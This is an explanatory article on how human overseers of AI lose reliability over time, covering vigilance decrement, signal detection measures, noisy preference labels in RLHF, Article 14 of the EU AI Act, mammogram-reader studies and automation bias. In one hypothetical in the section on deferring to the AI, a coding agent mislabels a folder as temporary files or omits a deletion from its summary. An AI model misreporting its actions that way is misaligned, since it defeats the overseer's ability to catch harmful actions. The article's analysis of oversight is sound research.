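# How Human Overseers of AI Become Less Reliable Over Time, and What Can Still Be Learned From Their Feedback

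## Human oversight and the assumption of constant accuracy

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of AI as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene when they see a risk. By this definition, their work is effective to the extent that harm becomes rarer or less severe. An overseer is anyone who rates, reviews or approves an AI system's output or actions. Overseers get tired, come to trust the system, lose practice and change jobs, but the standard statistical methods for learning from their judgements treat their accuracy as constant.

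Overseers do two different jobs. One is labelling answers so that a developer can train a model on the labels. In PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries judged the answers of 21 language models, one question was whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and suggested checking a recent source. The participant preferred GPT-4's answer. That choice is a preference label, a record of which of two outputs a rater judged better.

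The other job is approving an AI agent's actions while it is in use. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model running in a loop of planning a step, acting and observing the result. The software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's text into actions and can hold an action at a checkpoint until a person approves it. Suppose a coding agent told to free up disk space proposes to delete a folder. The overseer sees the command and allows or refuses it. If the folder holds the only copy of some customer records, a careless approval loses them immediately, whereas a careless preference label is one among many thousands and does its damage later, through training.

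### How a model learns from preference labels

Developers call this kind of training reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the usual steps. Developers take a model that has already learned to predict text and fine-tune it on good answers written by people. They then ask raters to compare pairs of answers, which is much easier than writing an ideal one. From the raters' choices they train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score, r, meant to predict which answers people judge better. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for straying too far from the fine-tuned version.

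The link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 2 gives the higher-scoring answer an 88% chance, and a gap of 4 gives it 98%. Training the reward model means finding the scores that make the raters' labels most probable. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the gaps.

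The formula therefore already allows for some "wrong" choices, since it predicts that raters will pick the worse answer 12% of the time at a gap of 2. But it makes the error rate depend only on the gap, so raters are assumed to make more mistakes when the gap is small, but not when it is late in the day. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that skips the separate reward model, uses the same formula and so has the same restriction.

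Liu and colleagues point out that a reward model can be accurate on average over the pairs that people compared and still mislead, because training pushes the language model towards whatever the reward model overrates. Errors in the labels therefore do not simply average out when the language model is trained. If tired raters make their mistakes mostly on one kind of answer, such as long ones, those mistakes can matter more than their share of the dataset suggests.

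### Catch rate, false-alarm rate, sensitivity and criterion

Approving or refusing is a yes-or-no judgement on uncertain evidence. Psychologists have long analysed such judgements with signal detection theory. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed applying it to people who check AI in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. Here the "signal" is an error by the AI, and the overseer flags an output to report one. Two rates describe the overseer's performance. The catch rate, also called the hit rate, is the share of the AI's errors that the overseer flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable outputs that the overseer flags.

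Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), combines the two into a measure of how well the overseer can tell errors from acceptable work:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. An overseer who catches 90% of errors at a false-alarm rate of 5% has d′ = 1.282 + 1.645, or about 2.93. An overseer who flags errors and good work equally often has a d′ of zero.

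The criterion, c, measures how much evidence of a problem the overseer needs before flagging an item. It equals minus half the sum of the same two z-values, which is 0.18 for this overseer. If c were zero, the share of faulty items the overseer misses would equal the share of sound items they flag. A higher c means a stricter criterion, so the overseer flags fewer items of both kinds.

Measuring sensitivity (d′) separately from the criterion helps because the same drop in catches can have two different causes. Suppose the catch rate falls from 90% to 73%. If false alarms have also fallen, from 5% to 1%, then d′ is still about 2.9 and the criterion has risen to 0.86. The overseer can still tell good work from bad as well as before but has become reluctant to object. If false alarms have stayed at 5%, d′ has dropped to about 2.3, and the overseer has become worse at seeing errors. A manager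 might treat the first problem by changing what happens to people who object, but that would do little for the second.

Overall accuracy hides all this, particularly when errors are rare. If 2 outputs in 100 contain an error, the overseer with the 90% catch rate is right about 95% of the time, while someone who approves everything without looking is right 98% of the time.

Measured figures can be far below the textbook case. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, with errors planted in some of the assessments. They caught 44% of the errors with a 10% false-alarm rate, a d′ of about 1.1. They caught 51% of the errors where the AI had reported something that was not there, but only 40% where it had missed something that was. A catch rate therefore depends partly on which errors the AI makes, and it can change when the AI changes even if the overseer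 does not.

The criterion can also shift by itself. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave recommendations to five language models acting as overseers and varied how detailed an account of the checking came with each one. The result is not evidence about human fatigue or trust, but it illustrates how tracking only the catch rate can miss a shift in the criterion. Pooled catch rates stayed above 99% throughout, while the most susceptible overseer went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%.

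Papers differ in what they count as a hit. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) defines a "hit" as accepting correct advice from the AI and a "false alarm" as accepting incorrect advice, and counts only cases where the person at first disagreed with the AI. Leaving aside that last condition, the overseer from the example would have a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The d′ stays the same under this convention, but the criterion changes sign, so "stricter" in one paper may be "more lenient" in another.

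Preference labels need a simpler measure, because a rater who must pick one of two answers has no threshold for objecting. The natural measure is the flip rate, η_t, which is the probability that a label given at time t is the reverse of what a careful overseer would give.

### Where constant accuracy enters

In these terms, the assumption is that η_t is the same for every t or, for approvals, that the catch rate and false-alarm rate measured at the start still hold months later.

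The basic Bradley–Terry model goes further and treats all raters as interchangeable. Liu and colleagues are clear that this is unrealistic, since raters differ in "expertise, attention, values, and consistency". The common repair gives each rater j a reliability parameter, β_j:

P(rater j prefers A to B) = σ(β_j × (r(A) − r(B))).

With a score gap of 2, a rater with β = 1 picks the better answer 88% of the time, and a rater with β = 0.25 picks it 62% of the time. At β = 0, the rater chooses at random. More elaborate versions let β depend on the type of prompt or the rater's background.

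In the formulations that the survey collects, β does not depend on time. This is clearest in the survey's account of active learning, where an algorithm decides at each step which pair of answers to send to which rater. The pair and the choice of rater both have a time index, but β_j does not. A rater who looked reliable in the first week therefore still counts as reliable in the thirtieth, and an algorithm that favours reliable raters may keep sending that person more work. The Dawid–Skene model, the classic method for estimating raters' error rates from their disagreements, also gives each rater one fixed set of rates.

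The assumption is understandable, because many labelling projects are short and sparse data can't support a reliable estimate of a separate β for every rater at every moment. It also underlies the classical result that the error of the estimated scores shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so four times as many labels halve the error. But that result holds only if the process that produces the labels stays the same from the first label to the last.

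European law takes more account of human weakness, though it does not specifically address decline. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be enabled to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it.

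Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate and does not require anyone to measure an overseer's accuracy a second time. This could matter for its two-person rule. If the two checkers' errors are independent, 1% of false matches get past both when each checker catches 90%, but 16% get past when each catches only 60%.

Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept the article's wording but changed the dates when it takes effect. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses (Annex III), and from 2 August 2028 to systems that fall under EU product-safety laws (Annex I). The amendment's preamble cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Systems already on the market by those dates must comply only if their design later changes significantly,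 although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

### Four timescales of change

Within minutes, people watching for rare events begin to miss more of them, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Averaging their accuracy over a whole shift hides this decline, and so does always testing them first thing in the morning.

Trust and habit plausibly build over weeks. Some of this is sensible, since a person who has seen several hundred good outputs has reason to check the next one less closely. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users of AI agents adjusted their oversight to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Some handed over the checking on purpose, while others did not notice at the time that their oversight had slackened. People could also stay busy in an exchange without thinking about its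 content, so a count of clicks or messages is poor evidence that anyone is checking. These accounts show that oversight varies with circumstances, but they don't establish a rate of decline. If confidence grows with use, one would expect people to check less over time.

Skill declines more slowly than attention, over months or longer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews studies linking sustained use of AI to loss of skill, weaker critical thinking and less ability to spot abnormal cases, and describes the evidence as still emerging. It also raises the concern that newcomers may never acquire the skills their seniors are losing. Taking a break at least partly restores attention, but it does not restore a skill that someone has stopped practising.

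Staff turnover does not follow a fixed schedule. It can make a rater pool, the changing group of people who supply labels to one project, less reliable even if no individual rater gets worse. If half of a pool with a 90% catch rate leaves and the replacements catch 60%, the average drops to 75% (assuming everyone checks the same number of items). Good recruits can also hide a decline among the veterans.

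### Falling reliability and changing preferences

Labels can also change because people want something different, even when raters are as reliable as before. For example, raters might begin to favour shorter answers because users have grown tired of padding, which the model ought to learn, or because the raters themselves are tired and short answers are quicker to read.

In theory, a loss of reliability is distinct from a change in preferences. A plain loss of reliability lowers β, which moves every choice towards 50:50 but keeps the answers in the same order. A change in preferences alters the scores, r, so that some pairs reverse while the choices stay decisive. But a tired rater may not answer at random. One who falls back on a rule such as "take the shorter one" produces consistent, decisive labels that look just like a new preference.

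Turnover complicates this further, because new raters may have different values as well as less experience. Liu and colleagues treat variation between the people in PRISM as something to study, not as noise to remove. Langer and colleagues note that, for judgements of fairness, someone has to choose a standard before it makes sense to call an output an error. Correct answers can also change over time. In 2017, a rater comparing the two answers about South Africa would have been right to choose Zuma, but he left office in February 2018.

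The definition of the flip rate suggests a check in which the same rater sees the same pair again, when rested and with plenty of time. If the rater returns to the old choice, the new one was probably a slip, but if the rater repeats the new choice, the preference may well have changed. This check should work reasonably well for fatigue, but it works badly for lost skill, because an overseer who can no longer recognise an error will approve it again even when rested.

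## Fatigue during a shift

During the Second World War, the British air force wanted to know why its radar operators were missing German submarines, as Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues recount in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025). Norman Mackworth reproduced the monotony of the operators' work in his classic laboratory experiments on the vigilance decrement, published in 1948. Observers watched a clock hand move in regular steps for two hours and had to report the rare occasions when it jumped two steps at once. Their detection rate dropped steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that.

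Klein and Feltmate, who review the research since Mackworth's in *The vigilance decrement* (2025), report that he also found that a half-hour break, a telephone call, or feedback on how well the observer was doing could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In another early experiment, people watched a similar clock while also responding to flashes of light, and a 30-second pause every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. So fairly short interruptions can help, at least in the laboratory, and telling people to concentrate is probably no substitute.

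### Criterion, sensitivity or attention

Psychologists have argued since 1963 about what causes the decline. That year Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that the criterion rises while sensitivity stays the same. Their evidence was incomplete, because catches had not declined in their experiments. But two years later they again found no fall in sensitivity (d′) when people watched a light flash every 3.5 seconds, looked for slightly brighter flashes and rated how sure they were each time.

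Jane Mackworth and Taylor, also in 1963, came to the opposite conclusion. Their observers watched for brief pauses in a moving clock hand, and their sensitivity (d′) fell as the session went on. It fell even when they had to make a forced choice, so reluctance to report couldn't explain the drop. Preference labels are also forced choices, so a loss of sensitivity can spoil them but a stricter criterion can't.

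Jerison and Pickett raised a third possibility in the same year, that the observer sometimes stops paying attention to the display. A daydreaming observer reports nothing, so catches and false alarms both fall. Items that an overseer answers by default, without paying attention, are now called lapses. Klein and Feltmate point out that a spell of lapses looks statistically much like a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity.

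Differences between the tasks seem to explain part of the disagreement. Raja Parasuraman argued in the 1970s that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly and the observer has to compare each one with a standard held in memory. In one experiment, he had people listen either for a tone hidden in a burst of noise or for a tone slightly louder than usual, at 15 or 30 sounds a minute. Catches and false alarms fell in every version, but d′ fell only when people had to remember the usual loudness and the sounds came at the faster rate. But a 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues found that measured sensitivity fell in most of 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies, including many that were not both fast and memory-based.

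### A worked example

Suppose the overseer from the earlier example, who had a 90% catch rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, drops to a 70% catch rate by the end of a shift. Each explanation predicts a different false-alarm rate at that point.

If only the criterion has changed, d′ is still 2.93. The z-value of a 70% catch rate is 0.52, so the z-value of the false-alarm rate must be 0.52 − 2.93 = −2.40, or a rate of about 0.8%. If the overseer has lost sensitivity and false alarms are still at 5%, d′ has dropped to 0.52 + 1.64, or about 2.17. If the overseer is lapsing instead, approving a fraction λ of items without looking and judging the rest as well as before, then 0.90 × (1 − λ) = 0.70. That makes λ about 22%, and false alarms fall in the same proportion, to 3.9%.

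| What changed | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Measured d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (start of shift) | 90% | 5% | 2.93 |
| Stricter criterion | 70% | 0.8% | 2.93 |
| Lower sensitivity, same false alarms | 70% | 5% | 2.17 |
| Lapses on 22% of items | 70% | 3.9% | 2.29 |

The last row shows the pitfall that Klein and Feltmate describe. This overseer's d′ is still 2.93 on the items they look at, but the pooled figures make it look as if their sensitivity has fallen considerably.

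The remedies differ because telling an overseer to flag things more readily has different effects in each case. An overseer whose criterion has risen can return to a 90% catch rate with 5% false alarms. One whose d′ has dropped to 2.17 can get back to 90% only by raising false alarms to about 19%, and would do better with a slower pace or a clearer display. For an overseer who lapses, the instruction hardly helps. If 22% of items go through unread, the catch rate can't exceed 78%, however readily the overseer flags the rest. Shorter sessions or more frequent breaks seem more likely to help.

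Telling these cases apart takes a lot of data. In the example, the overseer would raise 8 false alarms among 1,000 acceptable outputs under a stricter criterion, 50 with lower sensitivity and 39 with lapses. The count of 8 is easy to distinguish, but 50 and 39 are hard to tell apart because chance moves a count of 50 up or down by about 7. If the overseer had started with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the expected counts would be roughly 0, 5 and 4, and even 1,000 acceptable outputs would do little to distinguish the cases.

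People in most vigilance experiments rarely raise false alarms, so their false alarm rate has almost no room to fall. If they adopt a stricter criterion, the change shows up only as fewer catches, which lowers d′ and so looks like lost sensitivity. Thomson and colleagues demonstrated this by having people watch a stream of words for the names of four-legged animals. For one group, the researchers added decoys, the names of animals without four legs, which drew more false alarms than the names of ordinary objects did. Sensitivity seemed to decline when the researchers counted responses to all the words. When they compared only the real targets with the decoys, the apparent decline disappeared, but the shift to a stricter criterion remained.

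### What recent reviews conclude

Thomson and colleagues concluded that there is little basis for the usual belief that sensitivity declines. Fraulini and colleagues dispute this, and Klein and Feltmate agree with them that Thomson and colleagues left out much of the older literature. They accept that floor effects and lapses can produce a false decline in d′, but they think it is unwarranted to rule out sensitivity loss in every kind of task.

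A newer method avoids some of the difficulty by varying how obvious the signals are. The experimenter plots the share of signals that people catch against signal strength, early and late in the session. With a stricter criterion, people need a stronger signal before they respond, which shifts the curve sideways. A loss of sensitivity makes the curve less steep. Lapses lower its maximum, because a person who isn't looking misses even the most obvious signals. The first study of this kind found all three changes. Hemmerich and colleagues note that later studies have found robust evidence only for the stricter criterion and lapses, and that when researchers analysed one large dataset this way, they found lapses instead of an apparent loss of sensitivity.

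Skinner and Giesbrecht argue in *Beyond detection rate* (2025) that the field needs a better task as well as better statistics. They propose using one in which most pictures appear for 0.8 seconds and an occasional one stays for 1.12 seconds. Detection declines within about three minutes, so experimenters could produce the decline many times in one session, and they could change the instructions or rewards to draw more false alarms. For now, a rising criterion is the best-supported explanation for the decline, followed by lapses. Sensitivity loss probably occurs in some tasks, though less often than the older studies suggest.

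### Exhaustion, boredom and rare errors

*An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* (Rann and Almor, 2025) describes three explanations for why attention declines over time. According to resource-depletion theories, sustained attention is hard work and gradually uses up a limited mental capacity. Underload theories instead attribute the decline to boredom, because watching for rare events is dull, so arousal sinks and the mind wanders. In the third account, people keep weighing the value of the task against other uses of their attention.

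Rann and Almor also ran two experiments in which a total of 123 people followed a target in a driving simulator for about 12 minutes while responding to signals on a second task. The decline began at different times on different measures and depended on how fast the signals came, so they favoured a mixture of the three accounts. The experiments were short, but a mixture would not be surprising. It would make jobs harder to design, because lighter work should help an exhausted overseer but could make a bored one worse. Mackworth's telephone call helped even though it was hardly a rest, which fits boredom better than exhaustion.

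A low catch rate may also be due entirely to how rare the targets are, because people miss a larger share of them when there are fewer to find. In a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun, observers looked at rows of six disks and reported any row in which one disk was larger. The share of rows with a larger disk ranged from 2% to 36%, and the catch rate and false alarm rate were both higher when such rows were more common.

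Signal detection theory predicts this even for an ideal observer. If a proportion p of the outputs are faulty, and misses and false alarms are equally bad, the criterion that produces the fewest mistakes is

c = ln((1 − p)/p) / d′.

Suppose an alert overseer with d′ = 2.93 is making as few mistakes as possible. If half of the outputs are faulty, the best criterion is zero, and the overseer catches 93% of errors with 7% false alarms. If only 2% are faulty, the best criterion is 1.33, and the overseer catches only 55% of errors and flags 0.3% of the good work. But a miss usually does more harm than a false alarm, and if it does about 50 times as much, the best criterion is back near zero. So a persistently low catch rate may mean that overseers have never learned how much a miss matters.

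When signals are rare, part of the classic decrement may also come from learning rather than fatigue. People who begin a session expecting too many signals will flag too much at first and become stricter as they learn the true rate. A reanalysis of 30 published experiments, which Klein and Feltmate discuss, supports this as a major cause of the rising criterion.

### Mammogram readers at work

The best evidence on whether any of this happens in a real job comes from radiology, where readers check large numbers of images for rare abnormalities and follow-up tests often show whether they were right.

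In English breast screening, two readers check each woman's mammograms and can recommend recalling her for more tests. If both read a batch in the same order and both tire, they are least reliable on the same cases. If one starts from the other end, a tired reader is more likely to be paired with a fresher one. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues tested this idea in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (2016), a randomised trial with 360 readers at 46 centres and mammograms from 1,194,147 women. The readers detected cancer in 0.88% of women when they worked in opposite orders and 0.87% in the same order. Rates of recall and of disagreement between readers hardly differed either.

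This is good evidence against a practical effect of fatigue within a batch, but it has some limits. The median batch had only 35 cases, and 40 cases take 20 to 30 minutes, about as long as the full decline takes in the laboratory. The researchers did not record how long people had worked or when they had rested. Readers did become less willing to recall women as a batch went on. An individual reader recalled 6.4% of women at the first position and 4.6% at the fortieth, with no detectable change in the cancers found.

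Many readers went through several batches without stopping, so the same data could show the effect of longer sessions. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (2024), Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues followed readers through up to 200 cases without a break of at least 20 minutes, which took most of them over two hours. They also counted cancers found in the three years after screening. The recall rate fell from 4.66% to 3.24% and the average time per case from 74 to 55 seconds, while the drop in cancer detection was too small to distinguish from chance. They concluded that overall accuracy had improved, because readers sent fewer healthy women for tests.

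Their estimate does not rule out some decline. The odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 for every five cases since the break (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 cases, this compounds to a fall of about 8% in the odds, with a plausible range from a 21% fall to a 3% rise.

The Norwegian figures are close to that. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* (2021). They estimated that readers caught 88.6% of cancers at the tenth position in a batch and 85.9% at the 150th, while the share of healthy women they correctly passed rose from 94.8% to 95.9%. Those numbers give a d′ of 2.83 at the tenth position and 2.82 at the 150th, with the criterion rising from 0.21 to 0.33. The Norwegian readers, in other words, could tell cancer from healthy tissue about as well as before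 and had become slower to object. (Backmann and colleagues counted only cancers that at least one of the two readers had caught, so the true catch rates are lower.)

The English group offers a plausible reason why readers might miss so few additional cancers when their criterion becomes stricter. English readers may recall patients so readily at the start of a session that the cases they stop recalling later include hardly any cancers. Overseers who flag few cases to begin with would miss more real problems if their criterion tightened by the same amount.

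### Time of day and the working week

The pattern over a whole day is less consistent. In *Effect of time of day on radiology image interpretations* (2020), Alshabibi, Suleiman and colleagues studied 197 test sessions by mammogram readers at annual conference workshops, where each reader judged 60 cases, a third of them abnormal. The readers' ability to identify cancers did not vary significantly with the time of day, but the share of normal cases they correctly passed did. That share was 82.74% between 8 and 10 am, 71.70% between 10 am and noon, 81.39% in mid-afternoon and 73.95% between 4 and 6 pm, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Reading Mammograms?* (2020).

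This is weak evidence of fatigue at best, though people often cite it as such. Performance recovered in the afternoon and then fell again, whereas steady tiring would produce a continuous decline. The study also compared different radiologists who happened to take the test at different hours. The researchers ruled out fatigue because a two-hour session doesn't resemble a working day, and suggested instead that the threshold for calling something cancer shifts with the time of day. In the late morning it moved towards more false alarms, the opposite of the change within a screening session.

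Two other results fit fatigue better. MDedge's *Radiologist fatigue affects breast imaging interpretation* describes research by Michael Bernstein and colleagues on more than 97,000 screening mammograms. Less experienced radiologists recalled more women and raised more false alarms the more hours they had worked that day. The review *Fatigue in radiology* describes an experiment in which Krupinski and colleagues had 40 readers look for bone fractures in 60 cases before and after a day of clinical work. Their accuracy, measured as the area under the curve, fell from 0.885 to 0.852. This measure is the chance that a reader rates a random fractured case as more suspicious than a random normal one, so it doesn't depend on the criterion. Under the usual assumptions, the fall corresponds to a drop in d′ from about 1.7 to 1.5. A full day's work may therefore reduce sensitivity even though two hours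 of screening does not.

Jan Vosshenrich and colleagues studied writing instead of detection. At University Hospital Basel, they compared 117,402 draft reports by residents, doctors training as specialists, with the final versions edited by senior radiologists. They scored how similar the two versions were, with 1 meaning identical. On Fridays the average score fell from 0.85 at 8 in the morning to 0.69 at 5 in the afternoon, and on late shifts it fell steadily from Monday to Friday. The score can't separate one type of error from another, as the Radiological Society of North America's news service explains in *Study Shows Fatigue Affects Quality of Radiology Resident Reporting*. A rewritten sentence may count for more than a missed tumour. The senior radiologists were presumably getting tired too, which could have led them to edit less, hiding some of the decline, or to edit differently.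 Even so, the study comes closer than the clock experiments to the work of someone who evaluates long text.

### Breaks and feedback outside the laboratory

Some employers already schedule work around the vigilance decrement. The 2024 analysis of English screening cites rules that call for a break every 10 to 15 minutes in cervical screening and every 20 to 30 minutes in airport baggage security. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think these rules rely too heavily on laboratory results. In their own data, readers returning after at least eight hours away initially recalled about 5% of women, and those returning from shorter breaks initially recalled a smaller share. Breaks partly reset the readers' criterion for recall, which led to more false alarms without a detectable gain in cancers found. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting mammogram readers decide when to stop.

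A study of baggage screeners also supports letting people choose when to rest. Screeners who worked for up to 60 minutes with the option of a break detected about the same share of simulated threats as those who worked the usual 20 minutes at a time. The Basel residents, by contrast, seemed to benefit from scheduled rest, since their drafts needed less editing for a while after lunch. Breaks probably help most when sensitivity or attention is failing. If the criterion has drifted, a break may restore the catch rate, but it also brings back the false alarms.

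There is less evidence on feedback at work. *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms* compared 21 radiologists who routinely read mammograms. Those who received feedback had 37% higher odds of correctly judging a healthy woman to be cancer-free, but showed no clear difference in the cancers they caught. The sample was small and feedback was not randomly assigned, so it may not have caused the difference. The radiologists also received feedback as a general part of their job, whereas Mackworth gave it during the session. Feedback during a session is hard to provide for AI output, because someone must already know the right answer.

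### The parole judges

The best-known claim about tired decision-makers comes from outside radiology. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges who headed parole boards. Two meal breaks divided each day into three sessions. About 65% of rulings favoured the prisoner at the start of a session, almost none did by the end, and the rate returned to about 65% after the break. The researchers suggested that mentally depleted judges fall back on the easier choice, which is to refuse and leave things as they are. Refusals took 5.2 minutes on average, compared with 7.4 for favourable rulings.

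This interpretation depends on the order of the cases being unrelated to their merits. Danziger and colleagues argued that it was unrelated, because the order followed the arrival of the prisoners' lawyers, who couldn't see the proceedings, and because judges didn't know the details of the next case when they chose to take a break. Critics replied that the judges may have arranged the cases by difficulty. They also raised a statistical objection, which a simulation supports. If favourable rulings take longer and judges avoid starting a long case just before lunch, refusals will collect at the end of the session even if nobody is tired. This explanation requires judges to have some idea of how long the next case will take, which the official procedure made difficult but perhaps not impossible.

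Both objections appear in *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, a study of bank officers deciding on credit applications. Its design deals with the first better than the study of judges does, because an electronic system set the order of cases and the officers could not change it. The swing in the judges' rulings, from 65% to nearly zero, is much larger than any change in the mammogram data, which is a reason to suspect that the order of cases produced at least part of it. The rulings also can't be checked against correct answers, so they show that the judges refused more often but not that their decisions got worse.

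The idea of a default is still useful for thinking about AI oversight, since the easy choice depends on the job. A parole judge's easy choice is to refuse parole, a mammogram reader's is to pass the case as healthy, and that of someone reviewing an agent's actions is presumably to click "approve".

### From brief signals to long AI outputs

None of these studies had people read long AI answers, so applying them takes some guesswork. The classic decline in detection probably applies least, because Mackworth's double jump lasted only a moment, whereas an error in a written answer stays on the screen. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection doesn't decline when the signal remains, and the mammogram data mostly fit that. Raters who work at their own pace can also stop, look away and reread a paragraph.

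In a long answer, though, a reader can notice that page nine contradicts page one only by remembering page one or going back to it. Parasuraman found sensitivity losses when people had to compare each event with something in memory. The losses occurred only at a fast pace, but careful readers may still be susceptible.

Reading faster may also be riskier with text than with images. Experienced radiologists can sense whether a mammogram is abnormal within a quarter of a second, and Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that this first impression guides the rest of the search and limits the harm from a shorter one. A long chain of reasoning can't be judged at a glance in this way. A wrong step in a legal summary or a block of code may look just like the right ones, and a person who skims past it will not catch it. Stopping sooner did little harm among English mammogram readers, but it would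 probably do more when the material is text.

For people who supervise agents, much depends on who sets the pace. If an agent waits for approval before each action, the overseer controls the timing, as in mammogram reading. If it continues unless someone intervenes, the chance to catch an error passes, as it did for the radar operators. Screeners in the baggage study also controlled the timing, and their performance declined little when bags came at a low or medium rate, but it did decline at a high rate. An overseer of several fast agents could easily face a similarly high rate of decisions, even if every agent waits for approval.

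## Deferring to the AI's answer

A rested overseer with plenty of time can still approve a wrong answer because the AI gave it. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid's wrong advice or to miss a problem because the aid did not flag it. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who studied it in aviation, described it in 1996 as using an aid "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information-seeking and processing".

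Researchers call the two forms commission errors and omission errors. Someone reading mammograms with software that marks suspicious spots makes a commission error if they call a healthy woman back for more tests because the software marked a harmless spot. They make an omission error if they miss a cancer because the software didn't mark it. The overseer of a coding agent could likewise allow a harmful deletion because the agent described the folder as temporary files, or overlook the deletion because the agent's summary left it out.

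Fatigue can make a reader miss the same errors as deference does, but taking the AI away should distinguish the two. A tired reader does badly with or without the AI, while one who only defers to it should perform normally without it. Rest should help the tired reader much more than the deferring one.

Following the AI is often sensible. If the AI is right more often than the overseer on some kind of case, and the overseer can't tell which of its answers are wrong, following it every time gives the best decisions. Following it becomes a bias when the overseer had, or could easily have had, information that should have changed the decision. Medical researchers often look for "negative consultations", in which a clinician first judges a case correctly and then switches to the AI's wrong answer. Counting these switches gives a clear measure, but only if the clinician answers before seeing the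 AI's answer.

### Better decisions with worse oversight

A simple model captures the main trade-off. Let a be the overseer's own accuracy, r the AI's accuracy, and h the unaided catch rate, which is the overseer's catch rate when they judge every item independently. The deference rate, δ, is the share of items on which the overseer adopts the AI's answer without an independent judgement. If those items are a random selection, then

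accuracy of final decisions = (1 − δ)a + δr

catch rate = (1 − δ)h.

Suppose that a and h are both 0.85, that r is 0.95, and that the overseer's mistakes are independent of the AI's.

| Deference rate (δ) | Accuracy of final decisions | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 85% |
| 0.2 | 87% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 42.5% |
| 0.8 | 93% | 17% |
| 1 | 95% | 0% |

Final decisions improve down the table, but the overseer catches far fewer of the AI's errors. The AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 items. An overseer who never defers lets only 7 or 8 of them through but gets 150 items wrong altogether, mostly by overruling the AI when it was right. At δ = 0.8, the total number of wrong decisions falls to 70, but 41 or 42 of the AI's 50 errors get through. An organisation that tracks only the quality of final decisions would see a clear improvement.

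On ordinary days, the overseer in this example would make the best decisions by always agreeing with the AI, which would give the same results as having no overseer. But people usually want an overseer to catch the rare serious error or in case the AI gets worse. If r drops to 0.5 while δ stays at 0.8, final decisions are 57% accurate, compared with 85% if the overseer decided alone.

The model is crude, since an overseer who defers on easy items and checks the doubtful ones will catch more errors than it predicts. But the AI may make errors mainly on cases that people also find hard. If the unaided catch rate on those cases is 50%, the catch rate at δ = 0.8 is 10%.

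Deference and lapses also look the same in the overseer's record of flags. In the example, a deference rate of 0.8 cuts false alarms from 15% to 3%, and cuts catches by the same proportion. This is another reason to test overseers without the AI now and then.

### Experts, training and warnings

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the existing experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. They also reported that simple practice did not cure a related problem, complacency, in which people monitor an automated system too little because other tasks compete for their attention. They thought attention played a central part in both problems, so deference and lapses of attention may not be entirely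 separate in practice.

Newer experiments support the claim about experts, though experience seems to help. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust in the product, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Moderately experienced readers fell from 81.3% to 24.8%, and very experienced readers from 82.3% to 45.5%.

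Under the deference model, accuracy should be (1 − δ)a + δ when the AI is right and (1 − δ)a when it is wrong, so the difference between them is the deference rate, δ. If the mammograms with wrong suggestions were no harder than the others, this rate was about 60% for the inexperienced readers, 57% for the middle group and 37% for the most experienced. The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right, so anyone who watched them work with a reliable product would have had little reason to think that some were much better checkers than others.

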